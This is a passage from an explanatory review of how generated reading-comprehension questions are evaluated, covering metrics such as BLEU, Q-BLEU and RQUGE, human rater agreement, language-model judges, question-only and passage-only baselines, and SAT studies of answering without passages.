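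To obtain the ratings, the researchers took 1,000 questions each from SQuAD, WikiMovies (whose questions can be answered from a film database) and a set of questions about images. They damaged the questions by removing words of one type or changing the question word. Two of 25 computer science graduates then rated each question from 1 to 5 for whether it contained enough information to be answered. The researchers fitted the formula's weights to 300 of the ratings from each set and tested it on the rest.

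The measure of success was the Pearson correlation between a metric's scores and human ratings, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no such relation. On WikiMovies, BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.020 and Q-BLEU4 had 0.826, not far below the 0.934 between two human raters. Questions for a film database usually need little more than the name of the film or person, which suits a formula that counts names. On SQuAD, BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.065 and Q-BLEU4 only 0.233, while two human raters reached 0.823. Q-BLEU4 therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in the SQuAD ratings.

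The raters didn't see the passages or images, because early trials had shown that people use the source to fill gaps in a question. For example, anyone could understand "What is the drinking?" beside a picture of a cat with some milk. The ratings therefore measure whether a question is complete, not whether the passage answers it. "How much did the Harrow Bridge cost?" would deserve full marks even if the passage didn't give the cost.

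Nema and Khapra also trained a question-answering system on damaged SQuAD questions. Removing the function words cut BLEU-4 from 100 to 24.2, but the system's F1 fell only from 76.5 to 70.4, so BLEU greatly overstated the harm. Removing names gave the lowest Q-BLEU4, 56.0, but did the least harm, with an F1 of 73.8. A passage often makes clear who or what a question is about, so a missing name may matter less than raters who don't see the passage would think.

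### Answering the question instead

*RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) scores a generated question without comparing it to a reference question. As in the round-trip filter, a question-answering model answers the generated question from the passage. A second model, trained on people's ratings of answers, then compares this answer with the intended one and gives a score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no.

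One example uses a passage about Warsaw, whose hospitals are among the leading ones in the region. The reference question asks where some of the best facilities in East-Central Europe are. Changing "East" to "West" makes the question unanswerable, but it still scores 0.80 out of 1 on BLEU, compared with 0 on RQUGE, rescaled to the same range. A sound question about where a children's hospital in the city is located scores 0.07 on BLEU and 1.0 on RQUGE.

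Three volunteers rated 600 questions written by two generators, one much stronger than the other, for SQuAD, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. RQUGE correlated better than BLEU-4 with their ratings of answerability (0.604 against 0.273), relevance to the intended answer (0.551 against 0.213) and grammar (0.380 against 0.133), though it does not measure grammar directly. Q-BLEU did worse than plain BLEU-4 on answerability, at 0.227, so its gain on artificially damaged questions did not carry over to machine-written ones. RQUGE's lead was largest on SQuAD and Natural Questions, which its answering model was trained on. On MS MARCO, which was not in the training data, another metric matched it on answerability.

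The researchers also tested whether each metric could tell paraphrases of a SQuAD question from corrupted copies. They measured the chance that a metric gives a random paraphrase a higher score than a random corrupted copy, so guessing would score 0.5. RQUGE scored 0.715. BLEU-4 scored only 0.239, because a corrupted copy usually shares more words with the original than a paraphrase does. But when the corruption swapped one name for another from the passage, RQUGE scored only 0.57. If the answering model does not detect the swapped name, it will still return the intended answer. The round-trip filter has the same weakness.

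### Seven dimensions and 15 metrics

QGEval, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues published in 2024, provides a broader test. It contains 3,000 questions for 200 passages, half from SQuAD and half from HotpotQA. Each passage has one human-written question and 14 from different generators, all for the same answer. Three graduate students rated every question from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions:

- fluency, clarity and conciseness, which concern wording
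- relevance, meaning that the question asks about key information in the passage
- consistency, meaning that the question does not contradict the passage or add facts to it
- answerability, and answer consistency (whether the gold answer fits the question)

The raters found little wrong with the wording. Averaged over all sources, the questions scored 2.97 for fluency, 2.99 for relevance, 2.79 for answerability and 2.59 for answer consistency, the lowest. Questions that GPT-4 wrote after seeing eight examples averaged 2.93 over the seven dimensions, and human-written questions averaged 2.92. Most questions scored at or near full marks, so the ratings differed little between generators. The five best sources differed significantly from the five worst only on answer consistency.

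Fu and colleagues then compared the ratings with 15 automatic metrics, two of which are second versions of others. None correlated above 0.22 with the answerability ratings. The table compares the results for BLEU, Q-BLEU and RQUGE with those from the earlier studies.

| Correlation with human ratings | BLEU-4 | Q-BLEU | RQUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability, Nema and Khapra (SQuAD) | 0.065 | 0.233 | – |
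| Answerability, Mohammadshahi and colleagues | 0.273 | 0.227 | 0.604 |
| Answerability, Fu and colleagues | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.211 |
| Answer consistency, Fu and colleagues | 0.162 | 0.198 | 0.561 |

RQUGE's correlation with answerability fell from 0.604 in the study by Mohammadshahi and colleagues to 0.211 in the later one by Fu and colleagues, probably for two reasons. A correlation is hard to detect when nearly every question gets the same rating, and the earlier study had deliberately included a weak generator, which would have made the ratings more varied. The studies also defined answerability differently. Mohammadshahi and colleagues asked whether a question contained all the important names and facts, while Fu and colleagues asked whether the passage gave it a distinct answer. RQUGE was well ahead of every other metric on answer consistency, which is closest to what it computes. It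 is therefore a reasonable tool for finding questions that don't match their gold answers, but a weak one for finding questions the passage can't answer.

### How people rated questions from a language model

In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, Ma, Flor and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions for a reading test for American pupils in grades 3 to 12. They gave it ten passages adapted from Simple English Wikipedia and asked for three kinds of question, which required pupils to work out what a pronoun refers to, link two statements in the text, or fill a gap with general knowledge. The three researchers, all experts on reading tests, rated each question themselves. To pass, a question needed a correct answer, three clearly wrong alternatives, and content suitable for the age group.

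With the best of four prompts, 87 of 90 questions (96.7%) passed. The other prompts gave 90.0% to 95.5%. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the overall pass rate of 93.8% across 357 questions is a better estimate.

Far fewer questions, only 42.6%, were of the intended kind. The prompt that did best on this measure reached 60% for filling gaps, 53.3% for pronouns and 24.1% for linking statements. About a third of all the questions needed almost no inference. A question can thus be good enough for a school test and still not test the skill it was written for. Similarly, a prompt for span questions that need reasoning may produce questions that a reader can answer by matching words.

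These were multiple-choice questions, so the acceptance rate doesn't transfer directly to span questions. Some items were rejected because two options were correct, which can't happen without options. A span question can instead fail because its answer isn't a span in the passage. No pupils took the test, so the study doesn't show how hard the questions are. A later section covers the human validity ratings for YourBench.

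### What raters' agreement is worth

The three raters first agreed on whether a question was good enough in 87% to 90% of cases. Each then reconsidered the questions on which the other two had outvoted them, and agreement rose to between 90% and 97%. But raters who accept almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. If two raters each accept a random 94% of questions, they will agree on about 89% of them (0.94² + 0.06²).

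Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Ma and colleagues report a kappa for three raters of 0.57 for overall quality. The raters agreed slightly less often on the kind of inference, but kappa was higher, at 0.77, because their answers were more varied and chance agreement was therefore lower.

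*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), a UK Health Security Agency study, shows how hard it is to judge whether a question makes sense alone and has one valid answer. The team generated multiple-choice questions from government health guidance, and two experts sorted 150 early ones into five categories: valid, lacking necessary context, unclear options, wrong answers, and several equally good answers. For example, a question that asks how long patients should isolate without naming the disease would lack context.

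The experts agreed on 81% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.39. This kappa implies a chance agreement of about 69%, so the experts exceeded chance by only 12 of a possible 31 percentage points. Harris and colleagues explain that the experts struggled to decide how much ambiguity a valid question may have and how different the wrong options must be from the right one. A third expert helped settle the disagreements.

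This difficulty affects how far to trust any single error rate. Harris and colleagues later reviewed 800 questions from the finished benchmark and judged 5.5% invalid, mostly because a second option was as good as the official answer. Reviewers had discussed their disagreements on the first 150 questions, but only one person read each of the other 650. The published range of 4.1% to 7.3% accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that other reviewers would judge the questions differently.

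Discussion also raises agreement, so figures calculated afterwards are a poor guide to how much raters agreed at first. In QGEval's first round, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, was 0.354 for answerability and 0.181 for consistency. The raters then reviewed their conflicting scores and discussed those on which all three had differed, and the figures rose to 0.661 and 0.445. The final ratings are probably better, since two people can correct a third who misread the passage. But the first figures better indicate how closely a new rater working alone would agree with others.

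Studies are hard to compare because researchers use different scales and questions. Ji and colleagues reviewed recent human evaluations of question generators and found two-point, three-point and five-point scales, samples as small as 50 items, and one paper that did not report how many raters or questions it used.

### Language models as judges of questions

A language model can apply a rating guide to thousands of questions. Fu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge the answerability of 450 QGEval questions. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5's correlation with the human ratings was 0.195 and GPT-4's was 0.296. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning before the score, GPT-4 reached 0.356, the highest of any method. RQUGE reached 0.250 on the same questions. Newer, stronger models may do better, but even a perfect judge would have trouble reaching a high correlation with ratings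 that vary so little.

Harris and colleagues used the open model Llama 3 70B as a filter and checked it against their experts' verdicts on the early questions. The filter would have cut the share of invalid questions from about 16% to about 8%. But it flagged 44% of all the questions, and by a rough calculation about three in four of those were valid. The researchers accepted this because replacements were easy to generate. The same filter would be a poor choice for a small set of carefully written questions.

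Language-model judges can also make mistakes that a person would notice at once. In the ELOQUENT lab, a research competition, Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, had language models score answers to questions about a text from 0 to 100. They then shuffled the words of some answers or replaced the text with an unrelated one. Almost all the altered items deserved a score near 0.

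| Judge | Average score, intact | Average score, garbled or mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 65.5 | 13.3 |

One item paired a text about a Czech political party's election committee with a question about how bacteria produce human insulin. A model answered from memory, and Gemma, the judge, gave the answer a score of 95, even though the text contained nothing about insulin. If Gemma were checking a generated dataset, it might pass a question that the text doesn't answer, because it could answer from memory.

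These judges were small models, and they were grading answers, which a later section covers. The competition also had GPT-4.1 mini rank sets of questions, some written by language models and some by the experts who had created the texts, by how well they covered the material and how useful they were for study. It ranked the questions from the smaller GPT-4.1 nano above the experts' questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from another company, did the same, and changing the order of the prompt made little difference. Agreement between judges is weak evidence, though, since Šindelář and Bojar note that language models tend to rate other models' output above people's. The organisers had also adjusted the GPT-4.1 nano system on the test texts, which gave it an advantage.

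### Why ratings miss questions that need no reading

Human ratings are most useful for faults that show in the question or the passage. Raters can tell that a question is garbled, that the passage contradicts it, or that the gold answer answers a different question. They are less reliable at judging whether a question has only one answer, because they have to notice another way to read the question that its writer missed.

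Ratings are poorly suited to identifying questions that can be answered without the passage. None of QGEval's seven dimensions covers this, and neither do the criteria that Ma and colleagues used to accept questions. One of their examples of a high-quality question asks which organisms play a crucial role in removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, with the options animals, bacteria, plants and fossil fuels. The passage mentions photosynthesis, and the pupil is supposed to supply the fact that plants perform it. A pupil who knows that fact can choose "plants" without reading the passage.

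Adding a dimension to the rating form may not be enough to catch questions that can be answered without reading. In Säuberli and Clematide's study, the ratings did not reflect how easily the questions could be guessed, even though the instructions mentioned the need to read. Hiding the passage, as Nema and Khapra did, would help only if the raters also tried to answer the question. Nema and Khapra's raters judged whether the question contained enough information.

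## Experiments that take the passage or the question away

Hiding the passage and seeing who can still answer a question shows more reliably than ratings whether the question needs the passage.

A full experiment has three runs. In the first, a person or model gets both the passage and the question. In the second, the question-only test, they get only the question. This can catch guessable questions, such as the one about what destroyed the wooden bridge. In the third, the passage-only test, they get only the passage. This run looks for answers that stand out so much that a system can pick them without knowing the question.

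### Reading the gap

The difference between the full score and a reduced score shows how much the hidden text added. Some correct answers in a reduced run are luck, though, and the amount of luck depends on the format. Suppose a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. The score a is then

a = k + (1 − k) × c, so k = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

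A model that scores 55% without the passage on yes/no questions (c = 0.5) answers only about 10% of them without guessing. The same score on four-option questions (c = 0.25) corresponds to 40%. For span questions c is close to zero, because even a short passage contains hundreds of spans. The formula assumes that guesses are blind, so if a test-taker can rule out one option of four, it counts some of their correct guesses as knowledge.

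The result also depends on how researchers remove the passage. A model trained without passages can learn patterns in the dataset, such as which kind of option tends to be right. If researchers remove the passage only during the test, the model has not been trained to guess and usually scores lower. A high question-only score shows that the question can be answered without the passage, but a low score shows only that this particular answerer couldn't do it.

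### SQuAD with scrambled inputs

As of 2018, many makers of reading datasets had never reported how well a model scores when given only the passage or only the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran both tests on five datasets. For the passage-only test, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a random question. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them, so that a model built to pick an answer from a text still had answers to choose from.

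Besides SQuAD, the table covers three sets of fill-in-the-blank questions. The Children's Book Test removes a word from the sentence that follows a 20-sentence extract and offers ten candidates for the gap. The CNN set removes a name from the summary of a news article, and Who-did-What removes a person's name from the first sentence of an article and supplies a second article about the same events. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores and the others are percentages of correct answers.

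| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |

On the Children's Book Test, a model can fill 50.6% of the gaps without the story, while random guessing would fill 10%. With only the question, an older type of model did better than with the story included on missing verbs (55.7% against 52.5%) and prepositions (56.9% against 55.2%), probably because the rest of the sentence usually determines which word fits. Who-did-What looks worse than it is because its questions have only 3.5 candidates on average, so chance alone gives nearly 30%.

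The CNN dataset uses codes in place of names, which stops a model from using what it knows about a person. Kaushik and Lipton think this may explain why models that see only the question score low on it.

They also tested bAbI, a set of 20 tasks with passages and questions generated from templates. On the second task, a passage-only model scored 86% and the full model 100%. On the third, they scored 60% and 39%. The stories are so regular, with a vocabulary of only 150 words, that a model can often predict the answer without the question. Anyone who generates questions from a few patterns runs the same risk.

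Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed because the model needed both the question and the passage. The passage-only result supports this less strongly than it seems to. SQuAD has about 4.6 questions per paragraph, and a model that can't see the question can do no better than give the same answer to all of them. If all the correct answers differ, it can be right on at most 22% of the questions. The passage-only model's exact match was 10.9%, about half that maximum, so SQuAD's crowdworkers seem to have favoured answers that stand out.

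The question-only score of 4.0 has a more serious problem. For SQuAD, the replacement text contained the answers to all the questions about that paragraph, in random order with random words between them. A Harrow Bridge version might read "lamp Anna Teller seven flood under the Lune quarry green". The model, a neural network called QANet, could answer only by selecting a span from this text. The score therefore shows that QANet could do little with scrambled text. A person would do much better, since "Anna Teller" is the only name there and "flood" is the only thing there that could destroy a bridge.

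QANet also had little general knowledge. It predates large language models, which were trained on most of Wikipedia, including the articles SQuAD is based on. Such a model can answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whatever passage comes with the question. The score of 4.0 is therefore no evidence that a model that has memorised the facts needs the passages to answer SQuAD questions.

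Kaushik and Lipton recommended that everyone who publishes a reading dataset report how well models score with only the question and with only the passage. They worried that researchers have a reason to leave these scores out, because reviewers may be less likely to accept a paper that shows its own dataset is easy.

### Answering from the first words of a question

Some questions can be answered from the passage and very little of the question. Anna Teller is the only person in the Harrow Bridge passage, so a system that reads the passage and only the word "Who" from the question can answer "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" Neither the question-only test nor the passage-only test is designed to find this shortcut. The first correctly shows that the passage is necessary, and the second removes the one word of the question that the system needs.

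Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, looked for such questions in 12 datasets. They gave BiDAF, a neural network for question answering, the whole passage but only the first four, two or one words of each question. One example from SQuAD is a question about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The passage has a single date, November 2014, and BiDAF found it from the word "When" alone. The table gives BiDAF's F1 scores on three datasets with span answers.

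| What the system received | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 77.2 | 56.4 | 49.3 |
| First four words | 44.6 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| First two words | 25.0 | 30.3 | 18.5 |
| First word | 14.9 | 23.8 | 12.5 |

Given the first two words of each question, the system got an F1 of at least 0.5 on 22.4% of the SQuAD questions. The average SQuAD question has about 12 words, so for roughly a fifth of the questions the system could find all or most of the answer from a small part of the question. NewsQA's scores fell more slowly, partly because its questions average eight words, so four words are half the question. The most extreme case was QAngaroo, which uses database entries such as "country of citizenship, Henry VI of England" as questions. The first item alone, the type of entry, gave an F1 of 47.5, against 49.3 for the full question.

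The researchers also tested word matching, as Trischler's team had. For 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question contained the answer. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the rest. When BiDAF received only that sentence instead of the whole passage, its F1 rose slightly to 82.8, since there were fewer wrong answers to choose from. In NewsQA, the sentence with the most shared words contained the answer for only 46.3% of questions.

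Sugawara and colleagues then classed a question as hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only its first two words and the answer lay outside the passage sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard by this definition, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2. Some of the drop comes from using BiDAF both to select the hard questions and to answer them, since a question it gets completely wrong from two words is more likely than average to be one it gets wrong when given the whole question.

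To check whether the hard questions needed more reading, the researchers labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset by hand, without knowing which group a question came from. Of the valid SQuAD questions, 59% of the easy ones needed only word matching, compared with 22% of the hard ones. Hard questions more often required knowledge from outside the text. But four of the 30 hard questions were ambiguous, compared with one of the easy ones, so some questions were hard only because they were faulty. The researchers advised against building a new test from the hard questions alone, because this could introduce new biases.

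### Multiple-choice tests

Researchers have done more no-passage tests on multiple-choice questions than on span questions. The results are useful for comparison but don't apply directly to span questions, because a list of options helps a guesser.

These experiments usually use RACE, a large collection of questions from English exams for Chinese pupils. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, trained RoBERTa, a language model then among the best on RACE, with the passages removed. It answered 47.1% of the four-option questions correctly. For comparison, they wrote a new set, OneStopQA, under rules meant to prevent guessing. Of the three wrong options, one had to be a plausible misreading of the relevant text, another had to refer to a different part of the paragraph, and the last had to sound plausible but have no support in the paragraph. They also had online participants guess each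 answer before reading, and revised questions that more than 60% guessed correctly. RoBERTa scored 37.2% on this set without the passages.

Two later studies by a group at Cambridge University used ELECTRA, another language model. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) tested COSMOSQA, whose questions call for common sense, and ReClor, which contains logical reasoning questions for graduates. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) added DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, and IBM-Debater, in which a system decides whether a speech is for or against a proposal. The last column corrects for guessing.

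| Test | With passage (%) | Without passage (%) | Chance (%) | Without passage, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneStopQA | 86.0 | 37.2 | 25.0 | 16 |
| RACE | 82.9 | 47.1 | 25.0 | 29 |
| COSMOSQA | 84.5 | 68.5 | 25.0 | 58 |
| ReClor | 69.8 | 51.8 | 25.0 | 36 |
| DREAM | 86.0 | 46.1 | 33.3 | 19 |
| IBM-Debater | 65.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

Knowing the topic doesn't help a system guess a speaker's side in IBM-Debater, because its makers balanced the dataset with speeches on both sides of each topic. But with only the first fifth of a speech, the system was right 64.5% of the time, almost as often as with all the text it could take in, because speakers state their side early.

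Berzak and colleagues tested RoBERTa on RACE without showing it the passage or the question. From the four options alone, it answered 40.0% of the questions correctly, and adding the question raised this to only 47.1%. So most of what made RACE guessable was in the wording of the options, and it wouldn't carry over to span questions, which have no options.

The remaining part involves knowledge, and Liusie and colleagues give a typical example. A question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and one of the options is "David". A guesser can cross him out. To measure how far a question can be narrowed down in this way, they convert the model's uncertainty into an effective number of options. If the model gives the options probabilities p₁ to p₄, then

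- entropy H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)
- effective number of options = 2ᴴ

A model that gives David a probability of zero and the other three names equal probabilities has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58, and three effective options. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has about 1.2 effective options. A value close to 1 means that the model strongly favours one answer without the passage. The measure is also useful to test makers because it gives a value for each question, while an accuracy score describes only the whole set.

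Three graduate students tried to answer 200 questions without the passages. They were right on 91.7% of the 100 questions with the fewest effective options and on 31.7% of the 100 with the most, not far above chance. The researchers also calculated how much the entropy fell when the model received the passage. Reading the passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points on the 50 questions where the entropy fell most, and by under 25 points on the 50 where it fell least.

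These results suggest that models and people can guess the answers to the same questions, but Berzak's data show much less overlap. People recruited online guessed about 39% of the RACE questions and 32% of the OneStopQA ones. People and RoBERTa both guessed right on 18% of the questions in RACE and 12% in OneStopQA, which is about what multiplying their success rates would predict if their successes were unrelated. The results probably differ because Liusie's students saw only questions where the model was either very confident or very uncertain, and most questions lie in between. A model therefore detects the most obviously guessable questions well, but it will miss many that a person could guess and flag others that a person couldn't.

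OneStopQA also allowed a more precise test, because its writers had marked the part of each paragraph that a reader needs for the answer. Removing only this part lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 86.0% to 41.1%, which is 3.9 points above its accuracy with no paragraph. Makers of span questions could run the same check by deleting the sentence that contains the gold answer. If a system still answers correctly, the rest of the passage or the system's own knowledge was enough.

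### People who answer without the passage

Exams for people had the same problem long before anyone tested a language model. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues ran two experiments in which 197 college students answered SAT reading questions without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard in the real exam tended to be hard here too. The researchers concluded that scores on the reading section depended substantially on things unrelated to understanding the passages.

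Powers and Wilson tested new SAT questions for the College Board, which was revising the exam at the time. According to Education Week (1994), they gave the questions without the passages to 350 high school juniors and compared the results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the new test normally in 1990 and 1991. The 350 did better than chance but worse than those who had read the passages. On individual questions, the difference between the groups in the share of correct answers was as large as 21 percentage points.

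A gap of 21 points at most is small for questions that are supposed to depend on a text, but a difference between the two groups narrows it. Powers and Wilson had chosen verbally able students, who would be expected to guess better than average. A later study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, again found that scores were far above chance and correlated strongly with verbal SAT scores. It classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

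Freedle and Kostin argued in 1994 that the exam did measure reading. They used 65 features to predict how hard each question was, 46 describing the passage and 19 the question. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from Katz's side, reports that the passage features explained a good deal of the difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question features explained little. If people normally ignored the passages, the difficulty of the passages should hardly matter. According to Sorrells and Britton, in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (1997), Freedle and Kostin accepted that students can often answer without the text but thought it unlikely that they do so in a real exam.

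Katz's experiments show what students can do without the passage, while Freedle and Kostin's analysis concerns what they do with it, so the two sides were partly answering different questions. Katz's correlations can also be interpreted differently, because the strategies that worked best for Powers and Wilson's students, such as working out the theme of the missing passage, probably come more easily to good readers. Students could therefore use reading skill even without the passage. The experiments still show that a correct answer is poor evidence that a student understood the particular passage.

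Clues from neighbouring questions are the easiest part of the problem to fix. Sorrells and Britton report that Katz's studies found such clues in 25% of SAT questions. The SAT now asks only one question about each short passage. Giving a model SQuAD questions one at a time has much the same effect.

### Scoring each question for what the passage adds

Säuberli and Clematide compared questions written by people, GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama 2. The comparison used text informativity, which is answerability minus guessability.

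The texts were simplified news articles for learners of German, each with three multiple-choice questions. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 to write three more each, with wrong options that would seem plausible to someone who had not read the text. Six German speakers first guessed the answers to questions from only one source per article (the original set or one of the models), because questions about the same article often gave away each other's answers. They then read the article and answered the questions from all three sources. Both models also took the test.

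| Who wrote the questions | Informativity with people answering | With GPT-4 answering | With Llama 2 answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.294 | 0.267 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4 | 0.259 | 0.227 | 0.253 |
| Llama 2 | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.160 |

The highest possible score is about 0.5, because test-takers judged each option true or false and a blind guesser is right half the time. A question reaches that score if everyone answers it correctly with the text and can only guess without it. The human test-takers' score of 0.294 on human-written questions is therefore nearly 60% of the maximum. GPT-4's questions scored close to the human-written ones, and the difference is within the margin of error. Llama 2's questions scored clearly worse when GPT-4 answered them, but the human results are less certain because that test covered only ten articles.

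GPT-4's questions combined high answerability with high guessability. Many asked about well-known events, so someone who follows the news could answer them without the article. Human writers more often asked about the text itself, as in "What is the text about?", and included at least one such question for most articles. Such questions are hard to guess because several options remain plausible. They are of little use for a span dataset, though, because a passage seldom contains a span that states its topic. A writer of span questions can lower guessability by asking about details specific to the passage, such as the quarry that supplied the stone for the Harrow Bridge.

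Säuberli and Clematide point out that a question copying the passage's wording can score as highly informative even though answering it takes only word matching. They also warn against scoring a single question with one model, because one model gives one answer and can't show how people would differ. The six annotators agreed far less when they had to guess, with an average kappa of 0.683 with the text and 0.136 without it.

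*Evaluating the Knowledge Dependency of Questions* (Moon, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a related measure that leaves out guessability. It counts only the people who got a question wrong at first, and calculates the share of them who get it right after seeing the fact that the question tests. Suppose nine people in ten guess "flood" for the question about the wooden bridge, and the tenth gets it right only after reading. Moon's measure gives the question a perfect 1, because the only person who got it wrong at first then got it right. Text informativity gives it 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. Both scores are correct, but only text informativity shows that the question hardly needs its passage.

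Moon's team had 116 students answer questions from three science sets, with and without the relevant facts, and then replaced the students with 18 language models. Across all the questions, the two versions of this automatic measure correlated with the students' results at 0.74 and 0.80, but within two of the three sets the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. The measure could therefore be used to distinguish a poor set of questions from a good one, but it was little help in picking out the poor questions within those two sets.

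### What recent models answer with no document

Large language models write their own answers, so researchers can leave the document out instead of scrambling it. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search* (2026) reports such a test on MADQA, a set of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents, including government reports, financial filings and menus. As in a span dataset, the words of the answer must appear in the documents, but they may come from several pages.

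The researchers gave six leading models of 2025 the test questions alone and told them never to decline, to pick at random on yes/no questions, and to give their best guess on everything else. A smaller model then sorted the correct answers by type of question. The table combines the yes/no questions with those that name two options, such as "Which is larger, A or B?"

| Model | Correct with no document | Of these, yes/no or two options | Of these, other questions |
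|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75 (15.2%) | 34 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 (13.1%) | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 (10.7%) | 29 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 (9.7%) | 27 | 21 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 (9.5%) | 27 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 (9.1%) | 32 | 13 |

The average was 11.2%. The researchers attribute about 3 points of this to luck and 8 to facts that the models had memorised from public documents. Some answers do look memorised. For example, GPT-5 correctly answered that a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934, and that John F. Sopko was the US inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction in 2014.

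But the estimate for luck is probably too low. For every model, it equals half of the yes/no and two-option questions that the model got right, whereas guessing would get about half of all such questions right. If the test contained 60 of them, guessing would give about 30 correct answers, which is roughly what each model achieved, and the researchers' method would still attribute half of those to memory. The researchers report that the models were right more than half the time on these questions, so some knowledge was involved. Counting only the other questions gives an average of 5.1% for memorised facts, so the true figure probably lies between 5% and 8%. Even some of the 5.1% may be luck. For example, GPT-5 correctly gave 30% as the fee that the US Treasury charges for collecting debts, a round number that it could have guessed.

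The table also suggests that correct answers to the yes/no and two-option questions are mostly luck. The number correct ranges only from 27 to 34 across models, and the smallest Claude model did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the other questions, the number ranges from 13 to 41, and each company's larger model beats its smaller one, as expected if the answers come from memory.

No-document scores also depend on the instructions given to the models. MADQA's average of 11.2% is close to the 11.8% of questions that *RECON* filtered out, but the two figures measure different things. MADQA's instructions produce as many lucky guesses as possible, while *RECON*'s discourage them and its count leaves out questions that only one model got right. A no-document score is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the instructions and the number of yes/no questions.

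MADQA treats this no-document score as the most a model can get without reading. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly with the documents, the paper attributes at least 70 points to comprehension. That is too high for the stronger models, since subtracting GPT-5's own no-document score of 15.2% from 80% leaves about 65 points. GPT-5 answered twice as many of the factual questions without a document as GPT-5 Mini did, so researchers need to measure the baseline again for each new model.

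## Experiments that change the passage, the question or the training data

A model that needs the passage may still use only a few of its words, and removing the whole passage can't show which ones. Researchers therefore alter part of the passage and check whether the answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. They also change the training questions to find out where a model's behavior comes from.

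### The right kind of answer near the question's words

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, described a simple rule that answers many span questions. The rule picks a span of the type the question word calls for, such as a date for "when" or a person for "who", that has many of the question's words around it.

"When did the Harrow Bridge open?" calls for a date, and the Harrow Bridge passage has three. Only "1871" has "Harrow Bridge" and "opened" beside it, so the rule gives the right answer. The rule fails on "When was the wooden bridge destroyed?" The five words on either side of "1790" include "wooden", "bridge" and "destroyed", while those around "1868" include only "destroyed", so a system that relied on this count would wrongly answer 1790.

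Weissenborn and colleagues built a small neural network that did little more than apply this rule. It scored every span of up to ten words for its type and for the question words near it, ignoring the order of the surrounding words. Its F1 was 56.2 on SQuAD's development questions and 37.6 on NewsQA's. A second network, FastQA, processed the passage in order. Its F1 on SQuAD was 58.2 without any input features indicating which passage words matched the question, and 74.9 with two such features. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test questions, close to the 77.9 of the best competing single model, which had a much more complex design.

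The researchers then read a sample of FastQA's answers and found that the rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence that the network used the rule, because a careful reader would also have given the correct answers. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", from a phrase about Tibetan Buddhism, instead of Taoism.

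### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this weakness directly by adding a sentence that resembles an answer but isn't one. For "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?", their procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones, which might give "Who designed the Eton Bridge?"
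2. It picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list. For a person, this is "Jeff Dean".
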